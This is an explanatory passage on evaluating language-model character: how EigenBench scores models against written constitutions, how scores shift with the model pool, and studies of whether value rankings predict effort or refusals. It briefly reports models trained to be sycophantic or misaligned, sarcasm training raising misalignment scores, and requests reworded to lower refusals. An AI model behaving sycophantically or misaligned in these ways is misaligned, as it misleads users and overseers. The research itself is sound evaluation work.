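A trait profile ranks many traits within one model. A rating of 1241 for supportive means that the model prefers supportive to most other traits, but a model can prefer supportive to every other trait and still be less supportive than other models. EigenBench, the method of Chang and colleagues, instead compares models on one set of values, written as a short document called a constitution. An EigenBench score of 1573 for lovingness means that a model seems more loving than most others in the test.

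EigenBench gives two models the same scenario and has a third judge their replies. The judge first comments on each reply on its own, against the constitution, then picks the better one or declares a tie. It judges each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. The models that write the replies are not shown the constitution, so the test measures how they behave when they aren't prompted to adopt a trait.

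Every model takes turns as a judge. From a Bradley-Terry fit that allows for ties and for differences between judges, Chang and colleagues calculate Tᵢⱼ, the share of trust that judge i gives to model j. Each model's overall share t then satisfies

tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢ × Tᵢⱼ

so judges that score well have more influence. Chang and colleagues assume that kinder models are better judges of kindness, but they grant that plainspoken models may not be better judges of plainspokenness. The shares add up to 1, and the score is

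score = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(N × t)

where N is the number of models. A model with an exactly average share scores 1500, and one with twice that share scores 1620. With a single judge and no ties, the gap between two scores would equal their Bradley-Terry rating gap.

Chang and colleagues used this method to test Maiya and colleagues' loving version of Llama. The original Llama scored 1426 on the loving constitution, the lowest of six models, and the trained version scored 1573. An untrained Llama with the constitution in its prompt scored 1579, so by this measure training was no more effective than prompting. The result supports the trait study because the test used different judges and didn't ask the model to pick a trait.

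*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) extends the test to 11 trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, scoring each on all 11 constitutions. Training raised the score on the intended constitution by an average of 156 points over the original model. The gain was 241 points for sycophancy but only 15 for goodness, perhaps because the original model was already trained to be helpful and harmless. Every version trained on another constitution, including the one trained to be loving, scored lower on goodness than the original model.

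Training for sarcasm had the most worrying side effect. The sarcastic version gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the version trained to be misaligned. Prompting the original model to be sarcastic didn't have this effect. The misalignment scores should be read with some caution, because the method gives more weight to judges that are themselves more misaligned, and the paper acknowledges that such models may judge badly. Still, testing only for sarcasm would have missed this side effect.

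EigenBench scores depend on which models are included, because the average share among N models is always 1/N. When Chang and colleagues added two models to a group of four, they rescaled the original four models' shares to add up to 1 so that the additions wouldn't shift the whole scale. Three of the four scores then moved by 10 points or less, but Grok 4's fell from 1501 to 1478.

ValueArena, the public website for EigenBench results, sets the average score of GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1500 in every run. A score of 1600 is 100 points above that average on the constitution used in that run. If the three models scored 1560, 1500 and 1440 and the first were removed, the other two would average 1470, and resetting their average to 1500 would raise every score by 30 points.

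Scores on different constitutions are also hard to compare, because the anchors may be unusually good by one standard and ordinary by another. A model that scores 1400 on goodness and 1550 on misalignment isn't necessarily more misaligned than good. ValueArena advises treating comparisons across constitutions as directional only. Measuring a model's change from the original on the same constitution, as *Side Effects of Character Training* does, avoids most of this difficulty.

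### Preferences that did not act as incentives

A ranking can predict a model's choices well without predicting what the model will do in another setting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven language models would write better when they were promised a preferred outcome for good work. Each model first chose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting various policies. A Thurstone model, fitted separately for each language model and area, predicted an average of 94% of the choices left out of the fit.

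Some of those choices were easy, such as whether to save 1,000 people or one person of the same religion. But the policies had no numbers to compare, and accuracy on them was still 92%.

Zhou and Ackerman then set each model four writing tasks: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the entries with the outcomes hidden.

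| Comparison | Share won by the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51% |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 77% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 41% |

These shares leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons in the first row. The 95% interval for that row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any benefit from a preferred outcome is at most about 25 Elo points, compared with about 208 for the appeal for effort. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the preferred outcome, while 25 showed one from the appeal. Wider gaps in the ranking didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

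The other three comparisons show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference, but not why preferred outcomes made no difference. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may already have been putting in the effort they thought the task deserved. The harmful outcomes did lower quality, so the models weren't simply ignoring what the sponsor would fund. But training to avoid harm could explain that effect without any general motive to bring about preferred outcomes.

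The study tested effort, which a trait profile doesn't measure. So even if a high rating for "methodical" predicts choices between traits well, it isn't evidence that the model will work towards being methodical when nobody offers it the choice.

Other evidence suggests that rankings carry over to some kinds of behaviour and not others. In an interim write-up on the forum LessWrong, a researcher named Tim reported fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to the values that language models expressed in answers to single questions. The ratings correctly predicted between 62% and 88% of the comparisons left out of the fitting, depending on the model. For four of the more predictable models, they also predicted better than chance which of two values would be more prominent in longer conversations, and the predictions were more accurate when the two ratings were further apart. This test covered only 20 pairs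 of values, chosen because their ratings differed strongly.

Tim also rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly. Across all the models, this didn't reduce refusals. Grok-4 became more willing to comply on one of the two sets of questions, but Tim notes that chance could explain this.
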